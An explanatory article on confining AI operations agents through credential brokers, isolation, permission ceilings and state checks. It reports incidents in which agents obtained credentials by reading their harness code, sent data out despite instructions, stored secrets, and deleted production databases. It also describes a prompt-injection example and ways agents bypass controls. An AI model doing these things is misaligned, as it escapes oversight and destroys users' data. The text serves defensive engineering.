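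According to AWS, a company can now let an agent use an engineer's role and still apply different controls to the agent's requests than to the engineer's. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and these servers add a label to every request they pass on. The company could, for example, refuse any deletion that carries the label. This works only for requests that go through those servers, and an agent that can also run commands on the engineer's computer may be able to send the same request without the label.

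### Finding every credential

An operator who wants to narrow an agent's access should start by listing every credential the agent's user account can read, including those unrelated to its work. Credentials are often found in configuration files, environment variables, old scripts and command histories. Command-line tools, such as Railway's, also save login sessions on disk.

The list should record what each credential can do, because that may be far more than its creator intended. Part of this is easy to test on Railway. A query for the holder's name and email works only with an account token, so if it succeeds, the token can access everything its owner can.

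A company can be wrong about what its own credentials can reach. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway itself that October. An intruder broke out of the isolation around a customer's build (the process that turns source code into a running program) and stole a credential that the build servers used. Railway meant it only for work such as storing finished builds, but the internal system that scheduled builds accepted its holder as a trusted client. The intruder used it to read the records of other builds, including some of their secrets. The credential could also fetch saved copies of source code, including Railway's own, which helped the intruder find further weaknesses. The intruder eventually decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A credential's scope is limited only if the systems that receive it refuse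 requests outside that scope.

The usual sign that the list is incomplete is a credential being used for something other than its intended purpose. Railway's engineers learned of the theft from an alert about unusual calls to the service that stores builds, six and a half hours after the intruder broke in. At PocketOS, the sign was a request to delete a volume, made with a domain token, and an alert at that point would have been too late. A credential broker, which holds the real credentials and attaches them to permitted requests, leaves fewer secrets for an agent to find.

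### Separating production from test

A separate account for production protects it better than a separate environment within one account, because a single broad credential can cover every environment in the account. On Railway, for example, services in production and staging cannot reach each other over the private network, but one account token can change both. An operator could put production in its own workspace and run the agent under a login that does not belong to that workspace. Even an account token created from that login could not change production.

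Duplicating the production environment to make a test copy can undo the separation, because the copy may include production passwords. Railway lets users "seal" a variable so that running services still receive it but nobody can read it back. It does not copy sealed variables into duplicated environments, so the test copy needs its own credentials.

An operator can check the separation by regularly using the test credential to request something harmless from production. Any response other than a refusal means the separation has failed. Other warning signs are production addresses in test settings and test activity in production logs. Refusals of an agent's requests also need attention, because an agent that is denied access with one credential may look for another, as Crane's did.

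### Denying deletion of data and backups

Few routine tasks require an agent to delete a database, a storage volume or a backup. An operator can withhold permission for these deletions from every credential the agent uses and reserve it for a separate role that people use.

AWS allows an operator to set such limits above the level of a single role. AWS News' *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026) lists the available mechanisms, which include permissions boundaries and service control policies. A permissions boundary caps what one role can do, and a service control policy caps what anyone in an account can do. Let *R* be the set of operations that the role's own policy allows, and *B* and *S* the sets that the two caps leave open. The agent can then perform only the operations in all three sets:

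*R* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*

Suppose someone gives the agent's role full administrator permissions. *R* now contains every operation, but if *B* and *S* leave out volume deletion, the agent still cannot delete a volume. Such a cap could have limited a role with "broader permissions than expected", if the cap covered the operation in question and the role could not change it.

An agent that is banned from deleting volumes may still be able to destroy the data on them. Deleting a project or environment may delete the volumes inside it, and an agent that can write to a database can erase its rows without deleting the volume. To test the ban, an operator can create a disposable volume, use the agent's credential to try every known way of destroying it, and confirm that each attempt fails.

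The logs should then show refused deletions and no successful ones under the agent's identity, but these refusals can be easy to miss. Railway's API returns status code 200, which normally means success, even when it refuses a request, and puts the refusal in the response body. A monitor that counts only error codes would report no refusals, and a tool that checks only the status code could report to the agent that the volume had been deleted.

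Limits that are too tight also fail, because people work around them. According to 0xsikipon, Railway project tokens can delete a volume but cannot rename one, and the only workaround was to use a wider workspace or account token. When an operator sees a "Not Authorized" error followed by a new, wider token, they should probably fix the narrow token's permissions.

### Setting expiry times

Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. Suppose, hypothetically, that Crane needed to change a domain twice a month. Over 180 days, a permanent token would work for all 4,320 hours. One-hour tokens issued for each change would work for a total of 12 hours, or about 0.3% of that time, and if an agent came across an old one, it would most likely have expired.

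An access token that expires after an hour still leaves enough time for a nine-second deletion. Some programs also receive a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. If the refresh token is in a file that the agent can read, the one-hour limit offers little protection.

If a credential expires too soon, jobs stop halfway with authentication errors and may leave a change incomplete. A lifetime that is too long causes no errors, so the operator has to search for credentials that still work but haven't been used for weeks. On AWS, IAM Access Analyzer finds such unused access. The operator also needs a quick way to revoke a credential before it expires. Railway took ten hours from the start of the October attack to revoke and replace the stolen build credential, mostly because nobody knew about the theft for the first six and a half.

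### Wrong actions within the scope

These measures reduce what an agent can damage, but the agent still needs permission to do its job. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. According to AWS News, customers should therefore base permissions on how much impact they could accept, not only on what they intend the agent to do.

If the domain token had actually been limited to domains, the PocketOS database would have survived. An agent could still have used the token to remove the domains, leaving the rental companies unable to reach their software until somebody restored the domains.

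Nolan describes an agent that deleted a live site using authority it was supposed to have. An engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to update a website. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were safe to delete. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it destroyed the site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes. A credential limited to that site would have protected his other projects but not the site itself, because cleaning up duplicates requires permission to delete.

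Some permission systems can be more specific, for example by allowing an agent to delete only volumes tagged "disposable". This helps if the tags are correct and the agent cannot edit them, but tags can become outdated. If the online shop's volume 12 was disposable in March and an engineer has since moved the orders onto it without changing the tag, the credential still allows the agent to delete it.

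## Keeping credentials and controls outside the agent's environment

Even a narrow token is a risk if the agent can find it, and many agents can reach secrets more easily than PocketOS's agent could. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, many frameworks for building agents guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which the programs an agent starts can usually read. Such keys are typically *bearer secrets*, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, adds that somebody can persuade the agent to ignore the controls protecting these secrets.

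An operator can instead keep the secrets, and the checks on their use, somewhere the agent's code cannot reach. Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent this way after several failures, none caused by an attack.

### Three failures without an attacker

Microsoft's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* (2026), by the engineering manager Sanchit Mehta, describes the failures. In the original design, one machine held the harness, the credentials, the tools and any code the model wrote. The layout came from coding assistants, whose users are usually there to notice when something goes wrong.

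During an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired as designed. The harness was supposed to supply all credentials, but the agent read the harness's source code, worked out how it logged in, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the resulting tokens to disk for later use. There should have been a boundary between the agent and the harness, but they shared a file system, so the agent could read the code that controlled it. An extra check on each command would not have fixed this, because code running on the same machine could have changed or disabled the check.

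In another case, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was only a test image, but a customer's data could have left the same way. The agent's instructions prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed it, so the restriction existed only as text, as Lemkin's code freeze had.

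In the third failure, the agent was investigating a problem when it found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory, the notes it keeps for later sessions, with a reminder never to use it. The reminder could not help much, because the secret was already in two places where nobody replacing old credentials would think to look. Preventing this would have required a boundary between the tool's output and the model's input.

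Microsoft also describes a virtual machine that the agent wrongly shut down, but in that case the agent had proper access and misjudged the action. The company does not say how many such failures occurred before or after the redesign. The failures are easy to believe, because a company that sells an agent has little reason to invent them, but it is harder for outsiders to judge how well the redesign works.

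### Moving the model's code to its own machine

Microsoft first split the system in two. The model's reasoning stays in a trusted runtime, along with the orchestration (running the loop, choosing which tools are available and applying policy). The tools and the code that the model writes run in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, and only a narrow interface connects it to the runtime. Inside the microVM, the agent can freely install packages, start processes and change files, but it can't read the harness's source code, which is kept outside. Microsoft's product documentation describes the same split, so this part of the design has reached customers.

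A container would have been a lighter form of isolation. But containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that keeps programs apart, so a kernel flaw could let the agent's code escape to the host. A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware enforces the boundary around it. MicroVMs usually start more slowly, but Azure avoids the delay by keeping a pool of machines ready, according to InfoQ (2026). Isolation can still fail, as it did in the October attack on Railway, and the damage then depends on which credentials are within reach beyond the boundary.

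The microVM can open outbound connections only to destinations on a list stored where the agent cannot edit it. If the agent again tries to upload a screenshot to an unlisted service, the connection fails, whatever the agent's reasons.

The tools still need credentials to log in to other systems. Git needs one to send code to GitHub, and the command-line tools for Azure and Kubernetes need them too. If an operator puts those credentials in the microVM, every script and downloaded package there can read them. The list of allowed destinations offers little protection, because it has to include GitHub for the agent to work, and a stolen GitHub token can be used there.

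### One push through a credential broker

Microsoft's approach is a credential broker. Git requests a login as usual but receives a handle, a string that means nothing outside Microsoft's system. All outbound requests pass through a proxy, which replaces the handle with a real credential if the request passes its checks. Each handle works only once, for a single tool call, destination and operation.

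Suppose the agent at the online shop finds that the disk filled up because the servers keep their logs for too long. It writes a one-line fix and needs to push it, which means uploading it, to a branch called "shorter-logs" in the repository "shop/config". A branch is a separate line of changes that engineers can review before they adopt it. If somebody has already approved the push, it would go through Microsoft's design roughly like this:

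| Step | Check | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests the push | The runtime confirms that the person using the agent has a role that includes this tool | Its own request |
| Git asks for a login | The broker ties a new handle to this call, this repository and a push to this branch | The handle |
| Git sends the push, with the handle | The proxy confirms that the call is still active, that the destination and operation match, and that the handle is unused | Nothing new |
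| The proxy inserts a short-lived credential and forwards the push | GitHub confirms that the credential is genuine and permits the push | Nothing new |
| GitHub replies | The proxy retires the handle | Git's report of success or failure |

If a planted log line leads the agent to push to a different repository, the proxy blocks the push because the destination no longer matches. If the agent saves the handle to its notes, as it once saved a customer's credential, the notes contain only a useless string. The agent also no longer has to deal with expired credentials, because they are renewed outside the microVM.

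The proxy has to read the body of each request, because Git puts the branch name there. The web address alone doesn't distinguish "shorter-logs" from the branch that runs the live shop. Microsoft does not explain how its proxy handles this. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe the same difficulty with cloud permissions. AWS permissions can restrict a credential to one set of firewall rules, but they can't always restrict it to opening one particular port. He and Yu's broker therefore sends such requests through a proxy that checks the details against what was approved.

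The prototype also shows why the real credential should stay out of the microVM even if it is short-lived. The prototype's Kubernetes credentials lasted 60 seconds, but the shortest credential AWS would issue lasted 900 seconds. If a request takes three seconds, a 900-second credential stays valid for 300 times as long as necessary.

Brokers differ in how much they check. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. In the redesigned system, a small proxy beside each agent holds the keys and limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the keys, but these limits would not stop a request to delete a repository if GitHub is a permitted destination and the key allows deletion.

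*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) differs from Microsoft's approach by having a broker log in to the remote server and carry out the action for the agent. The agent receives permission for a narrow action and never handles the login. Like the typed actions described earlier, this probably has the drawback that somebody must define each action in advance. Microsoft's handles work with existing tools, which suits an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar faults.

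All of these designs concentrate the risk. The broker holds, or can obtain, every credential the agents use, so breaking into it would be worth far more to an attacker than breaking into one agent. He and Yu simply assume that their broker is secure. That assumption is more reasonable for a small program that runs no model-written code than for the agent's own machine.

A broker also protects only the credentials that tools use to log in. A permitted command can still return a secret as ordinary data, for example when the agent reads a configuration file that contains a password. This happened in Microsoft's third failure, which has the least complete fix of the three. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it. Such a filter can remove only the secrets it recognises, and it may miss a password made of ordinary words.

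### Borrowing a shared agent's authority

The broker described so far checks what the agent may do but largely ignores who is asking. In many teams, people with different permissions share one agent. Suppose a customer-support worker at the shop may view the servers' measurements but may not change anything, and she asks the team's agent to free some space by deleting volume 12. If the agent uses its own identity for everyone, and that identity may delete volumes, the request looks permitted. The broker attaches the credential, and the control plane allows the deletion.

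Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that uses its authority for somebody who lacks that authority. The support worker needs no stolen password and may not realise she has exceeded her permissions.

Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. Let *U* be the set of operations that the caller may perform and *E* the set that the agent's environment allows. The agent may then perform only the operations in both:

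*U* ∩ *E*

For the support worker, *U* contains no deletions, so the agent can't delete anything, however powerful it is. Microsoft applies the rule before the model starts on a request. The caller's role determines which tools the agent has, which systems the microVM can reach, which notes in memory it can read or change, and which credentials the broker may insert. Microsoft is also bringing the rule to its wider products. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) reports on Dynamic Permissions, a feature announced in October that gives agents authority for one approved task and stops them from obtaining any that their user lacks.

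Shared memory makes the problem harder. Suppose the support worker, who isn't authorized to request deletions, sincerely tells the agent that unattached volumes at this company are always safe to delete, and the agent saves this to its notes. A week later, an administrator asks the agent to clear some space, and it finds the note and deletes volume 12. Checking the caller's authority would not prevent the support worker from influencing this deletion, because the caller is an administrator who is allowed to delete volumes.

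Preventing this requires controlling who can write to the memory. In Microsoft's design, readers can only observe, and ordinary users can chat with the agent but can't change anything that affects other people's sessions. Operators can manage the shared memory and settings, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions. This would stop the support worker's note, but an administrator's session could still pick up a mistaken note from an operator. The administrator would then have to notice the error when approving the deletion, or the system would have to record who wrote each note and give it no more weight than that person's role warrants.

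The same applies to other things people share through an agent, such as its connections to outside services and its saved procedures. An operator reviewing a shared agent should ask who can edit each one and whose later requests it affects.

### Closing every route to an effect

The principle of *complete mediation* requires every route to an effect to pass through the control. The control is of little use if a route bypasses it, and an agent that looks for another way when something fails will tend to find that route.

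Microsoft found two gaps in its own system's controls, even though the designers were already looking for such gaps. An action blocked in one tool could still be carried out through another way of running commands, which skipped the check. Also, a server that supplied tools to the agent could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol between them had no way to detect the change. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps and still discovers others.

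*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, starts from the same weakness, since the gateway governs only the tools that somebody has routed through it. It offers three remedies and ranks them by strength:

- The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and raises an error if the agent also has built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
- A stronger one places the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway.
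- The strongest is a credential broker on the gateway, so that a tool which avoids the gateway has no secret to use.

This ranking holds for effects that require a credential. Microsoft's agent needed no credential to upload the screenshot, because the text-recognition service was free and open to anyone. Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped the upload, but a broker alone would not. A broker would protect against a leaked GitHub token, but blocking outbound traffic would not, because the agent needs to reach GitHub. An operator therefore needs both the network rule and the broker.

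It is hard to be sure that every route from the agent to the target has been found, so He and Yu make the target refuse changes from everyone except the broker. On AWS, an organisation-wide policy denies high-risk changes unless they come from the broker's role or a session the broker issued. The agent's own role can only read the system's state and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, the agents' accounts have no permission to create, update or delete protected resources, and a further check rejects any change that does not carry the broker's mark. An agent that finds a new way to send a change request therefore gains nothing, because the target does not accept such requests from it.

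He and Yu state that their guarantee depends on this set-up. If an agent still has an old credential that the target accepts, it can bypass the broker and all the approvals before it. People also need emergency access when the broker is down. He and Yu keep that access outside the agent's path, with separate logins and records. This works only if the emergency credential is not on a computer where an agent runs.

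Some routes pass through other programs, such as the deployment pipelines that many companies use to automatically apply whatever configuration appears on a repository's main branch. Suppose the shop's configuration includes a list of its storage volumes. An agent with no cloud credential could remove volume 12 from that list and push the change to the main branch. The pipeline would then delete the volume using its own credential. GitHub would allow the push, and the control plane would allow the deletion because it came from a trusted pipeline, so the pipeline itself would have become a confused deputy. A handle that works only for the "shorter-logs" branch prevents this as long as the pipeline ignores that branch. An operator who lists the agent's possible effects should therefore include what happens automatically after each write.

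Network settings can also leave gaps. Customers can route Azure SRE Agent's traffic through their own virtual network, where their firewall rules and logs apply. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, traffic to the services the agent depends on, such as the model, always uses Microsoft's network. Customers can also choose to send other categories of traffic over the public internet, for instance because an outside service is hard to describe in firewall rules. Each exception may be justified, but the customer's firewall doesn't cover that traffic, so another control has to cover it.

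### Carrying authority through a chain of agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which calls a tool, which sends a request to the control plane. By then, the request may include only the identity of the last program in the chain. The control plane cannot apply the rule about the caller's authority without the original caller's identity.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, sets out a design for keeping credentials and controls outside the agent's environment. It treats all work on one task as a unit, including work the agent hands to others. When the task starts, a broker issues a credential recording which agent is acting, for whom, and on what task. An existing extension of OAuth can keep a nested list of everyone who has acted so far. If a triage agent passes a job to a repair agent, for example, the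 repair agent's credential can show that it is acting for the triage agent, which is acting for a named engineer.

The task also gets a *capability ceiling*, which no agent in the chain can raise:

*C* = *T* ∩ *H* ∩ *A* ∩ *P*

Here *T* is what an approved template for this kind of task allows, *H* is what the person who started the task may do, *A* is what the agent service may do, and *P* is what the resource's owner and the organisation permit. Suppose an engineer may restart any service and delete volumes, but the template for night-time alerts covers only reading logs and restarting the checkout service. The repair agent can do at most those two things. When a scheduled task runs with nobody present, *H* is the standing authority of whoever set it up.

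Microsoft's handles keep the real credential away from the agent's code. Silverlock also ties each credential to a secret key that the harness holds, so a stolen credential doesn't work without the key. The standard Silverlock suggests for this covers a request's method and URL but not its body, where Git puts the branch name. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request before the check and then send it unchanged.

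Silverlock's most distinctive addition is the *Trust Ratchet*, which removes permissions as the task goes on. In his example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the routes to the processor and its support desk are closed. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attempt, and the network would block a direct connection too. The summary can contain only a status and totals, so the agent can't easily use it to leak the account history.

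A ratchet could also have stopped the calendar agent described by Doshi and colleagues, by preventing it from sending email once it had read about the medical appointment. But Silverlock's finance agent is only a worked example, and he reports no test of the model. He also expects the model to block some harmless work while the categories of protected data are still broad. An agent that reads customer data in a log might then be unable to contact an outside supplier about a fault, and somebody would have to authorise a separate task to do so.

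The chain also depends on every agent in it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If the triage agent in the earlier example leaves out the engineer's name or gives a false one, the repair agent cannot reliably recover the correct name. An operator can require each target to reject requests with an incomplete chain, but this will also block older tools that don't record the chain.

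Silverlock says he is not comfortable claiming that anyone can build a complete solution today for several people sharing one conversation. In his example, the agent summarises a discussion using revenue data that only Alice is allowed to see, and then Bob asks it a question. A credential can record that the agent is now acting for Bob, but the model's input still contains Alice's data. Silverlock cites a test on simulated office work in which agents violated privacy in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Microsoft's roles control which tools and notes a session can use, which is an easier problem than separating what the model has already read.

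Operations teams are starting to have to decide whose permissions an agent should use when several people share it. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft announced that Azure SRE Agent was joining Teams, its chat program, as a team member with its own identity. An operator can run a separate session for each person, but colleagues then lose the shared view of an incident that makes a common channel useful. The alternative is to give the agent only the permissions that everyone in the channel has, so one person with read-only access limits the agent to reading.

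## Making sure the agent acts on the current state

A request from the right agent, with a narrow credential, can pass every check in the broker and still do damage because the system has changed since the agent last looked at it. The shop's agent could lose the orders this way if it still treated volume 12 as disposable.

### Intended, recorded and actual state

The *intended state* of a system is what its operators want to exist. The *recorded state* is what a tool's files or database list as existing, and the *actual state* is what exists. *Drift* is a difference between the actual state and either of the others. Suppose the shop's operators want four web servers and their tool's file lists four, but one failed an hour ago. The actual state has drifted from both the intended and recorded states.

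Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* that the cloud has no central view of its actual state. Each resource has its own API for reading its current settings, and a program has to know that the resource exists before it can query it. Any overall picture therefore combines readings taken at slightly different times.

An agent works from another copy of the state, the text in the model's input. If the agent lists the volumes at the start of a session and deletes one 40 minutes later, the old list is still in its input, even if the volumes have changed. Notes in its memory can be weeks old.

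Drift can begin as soon as a tool creates a resource. *RIVA* (2026), a study of agents that detect drift, describes bugs and inconsistent provider APIs that produce resources with missing or incorrect settings without reporting an error. Manual fixes, automatic scaling and emergency work then add more.

### How Terraform changes infrastructure

Many companies write the intended state of their infrastructure in files and use a program to make the actual state match, which engineers call *infrastructure as code*. HashiCorp's Terraform is the leading program, with 62% of the market in 2025 according to Yang and colleagues.

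Engineers write a *configuration*, which might list four web servers, volume 7 and volume 12. Terraform records state in a *state file*, which links each entry in the configuration to the identifier of a real resource. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes used resource tags instead, but some resources and cloud providers don't support them.

The state file largely determines what Terraform does with each resource. If a resource is in the configuration but not in the state file, Terraform tries to create it, even if it already exists. If a resource is in the state file but no longer in the configuration, Terraform deletes it. A missing or wrong state file can therefore cause duplicates or deletions even when the configuration is correct.

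Terraform changes infrastructure in two steps, plan and apply. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step first reads the current settings of the resources Terraform manages (a refresh), then compares them with the configuration and lists what it would create, change or delete. The apply step makes those changes. If the state file's storage supports locking, Terraform locks the file during any operation that could write to it, so that two runs can't write to it at once.

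HashiCorp says each reading in a refresh takes hundreds of milliseconds. With 5,000 resources, 0.3 seconds per reading and Terraform's default of ten operations at a time, the refresh takes two and a half minutes, so the earliest readings are that old when the last one arrives. Providers also limit how many requests they accept. Larger users often switch the refresh off for these reasons, and Terraform then uses the settings saved in its state file without checking them against the real infrastructure. An agent trying to speed up a slow plan could easily find the same option in the documentation.

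An operator can also save a plan, review it and later apply exactly that plan. Terraform refuses a saved plan if the state file has changed in the meantime. In the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the user apparentlymart explains that the serial number and lineage in the saved plan must both match those in the state file. The serial number increases with every change to the state file, while the lineage is an identifier that stays the same through all later versions. Terraform therefore rejects a plan made at serial 41 if the state file has since reached 42.

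This check covers only the recorded state. If an engineer changes a firewall in the cloud provider's web console, the state file stays at serial 41, and Terraform accepts the plan even though the system has changed.

### Direct API calls and emergency fixes

An agent can instead send its changes straight to the control plane, as PocketOS's agent did. A direct call is quick and affects one named resource, but it provides no preview of its effects and doesn't update the configuration or the state file.

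HashiCorp recommends that agents only propose changes to the configuration. Its managed service then plans each change, checks it against the company's policies and applies it after approval. Each agent gets one state file so that a mistake can't spread to the others. HashiCorp sells this service, but a preview and a shared record are useful from any provider.

The process can be too slow in an emergency. Yang and colleagues learned from interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass it when they need to fix an incident at once, try out different settings, or switch on extra logging to find a fault. An operations agent does the same kinds of work and has the same reasons to bypass the process.

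Suppose one of the shop's servers is under attack, and the agent uses a direct call to move it to a stricter set of firewall rules. The attack stops, but the configuration still names the old rules. The next time anybody runs Terraform, perhaps to rename a different server, the plan includes a line that moves the attacked server back to the old rules. If nobody notices that line, the apply step exposes the server again.

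HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* demonstrates this with a similar change. Terraform has a refresh-only mode that copies the actual settings into the state file without changing the infrastructure. The next ordinary run would still undo the fix to make the server match the configuration, so somebody has to update the configuration too. The direct command in the tutorial also replaces the server's existing firewall rules when the engineer meant to add to them, which blocks remote logins. Part of what Terraform would reverse is therefore a mistake, and only a person or program that knows the purpose of the change can tell which part.

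If the agent creates a resource with a direct call, Terraform does not detect it, because Terraform refreshes only the resources listed in its state file. A server that an agent started for an hour of debugging could run for months.

Yang and colleagues' NSync system looks for such changes in the provider's audit logs, which record API calls from every tool. A language model infers the purpose of the calls and writes a matching update to the configuration. Across 372 test cases in five real Terraform projects, NSync produced a correct update within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. With a single attempt, the figures were 80% and 49%. Current models would probably do better, but somebody should still review each update, because Terraform will enforce a wrong one as the new intended state.

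An operator who allows emergency fixes can require the agent to propose the configuration change in the same task. Until engineers accept that change, they should look closely at any plan that affects the same resource.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev's agent used Terraform to delete his live site. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. He described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, writing as alexeyondata, and later in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

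Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He put it in the same Terraform project as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate. He also ran the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. He had recently changed computers and assumed the state file was in online storage, but it was still on the old computer.

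With no state file, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, but Grigorev expected five or six. The agent had started applying the plan and created some duplicates before he stopped it. He told the agent to delete only the new resources, using direct AWS commands, while he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer.

The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. It then suggested `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes all the infrastructure listed in the state file, because this would be simpler than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev had not noticed the swap and let the command run.

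| Moment | Resources in the state file | Resources that existed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work on the new computer | None | The live platform |
| After the interrupted apply | The duplicates | The live platform and the duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The live platform | The live platform and any remaining duplicates |

The command would have deleted only duplicates before the agent unpacked the archive, but afterwards it deleted the live platform, including its database. AWS restored the database a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

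Grigorev and the agent were wrong about which resources the old state file listed. A lock would not have prevented this, because nobody else was writing to the state file. A refresh would not have helped either, because the resources in the old file existed.

A saved plan might have protected the production database. If the agent had saved a plan for the deletion before the swap, Terraform would have refused to apply it afterwards, because the old state file had a different lineage. A plan made after the swap would have listed the production database among the resources to delete, and a person reading it, or a program checking that list for databases, could have stopped the command.

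Grigorev has since moved the state file to online storage, so it no longer depends on one computer. He also gave the new website its own Terraform project, which limits what one destroy command can delete. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He told Rootly that he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he would have known what unpacking that file into that folder would do.

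### A production database in the place of a test one

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal website. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* quotes a Reddit post in which the developer complained that the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes.

The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that records changes to that structure in a series of files called migrations. One Prisma command replays the migrations in a *shadow database*, a disposable database used only for the comparison. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's address. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because its contents are supposed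 to be worthless.

All 22 tables were affected. Prisma then started rebuilding the structure from an outdated folder of migrations, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Two of the tables were missing from that folder, so they disappeared completely. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Prisma 8, the newest version, does not use a shadow database. It keeps a marker in each database that identifies the current version of the database's structure, and it refuses to run a migration unless the marker matches the migration's starting point. Madden writes that this catches a wrong connection address, but it does so only if the intended database and the connected one are at different versions, and a test database is often at the same version as production. A separate label identifying a database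 as production would cover that case.

### The DynamoDB outage

An agent can act on a *stale check*, one whose result was true when the agent made it but false by the time the action took effect. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of this flaw in language-model agents, describes how an agent reads the state of a resource in one step and assumes in a later step that nothing has changed. The gap between the two steps tends to be long because the model has to process what it has read. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which examines agents that operate web browsers, puts this delay at seconds and sometimes longer.

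Ordinary programs also act on stale checks. In October 2025, one such check caused an outage of DynamoDB, an AWS database service that many other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to a timing flaw in conventional automation.

The automation managed DNS records, which translate a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produced a new plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic for each endpoint (a name that customers' programs connect to). Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied, then updated the endpoints one by one.

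Calling the two Enactors involved A and B, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A made its check and began applying its plan, but unusual delays forced it to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime.
3. Enactor B quickly applied one of the newer plans to every endpoint. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At about the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the newer plan with its own old one.
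5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age. The main endpoint was now using that plan, so its record lost every address.

Programs could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but knock-on failures in other services lasted about 14 and a half hours in total.

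Each update was a transaction, so the endpoint received either the whole plan or none of it. This prevented the two Enactors from leaving an endpoint with a mixture of two plans, but it did not prevent an old plan from replacing a newer one. The clean-up seems to have had a similar gap. AWS says that it selected plans by age, and does not mention any check at the moment of deletion for whether an endpoint was using them.

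### Refusing the old plan

Enactor A's check was correct, but it came too early. A *fencing number* moves the check to every write. Each new plan gets a higher number than the one before, and each write includes the number of its plan. The target stores the highest number it has accepted, *h*. When a write arrives with number *n*, the target applies this rule:

If *n* ≥ *h*, accept the write and set *h* to *n*. Otherwise, refuse it.

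The comparison and the write have to be *atomic*, meaning that they happen as one step that no other write can interrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Enactor A has plan 100, Enactor B has plan 140, and every endpoint starts with plan 99:

| Write | *h* before the write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A sends plan 100 to a minor endpoint | 99 | Accepted |
| B sends plan 140 to the minor endpoint | 100 | Accepted |
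| B sends plan 140 to the main endpoint | 99 | Accepted |
| A sends plan 100 to the main endpoint | 140 | Refused |

The clean-up then deletes plan 100, which no endpoint is using, and DynamoDB stays reachable. Enactor A can discard its old plan and fetch the latest one. The rule does not depend on time, so it works no matter how long Enactor A was delayed.

After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It promised that before switching them back on it would fix the flaw, but did not say how.

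### Locks and leases

Another approach is to let only one program write at a time. A program takes a *lock* before it starts and releases it when it finishes, while other programs wait. If the program holding the lock crashes before releasing it, the lock stays in place and somebody has to remove it.

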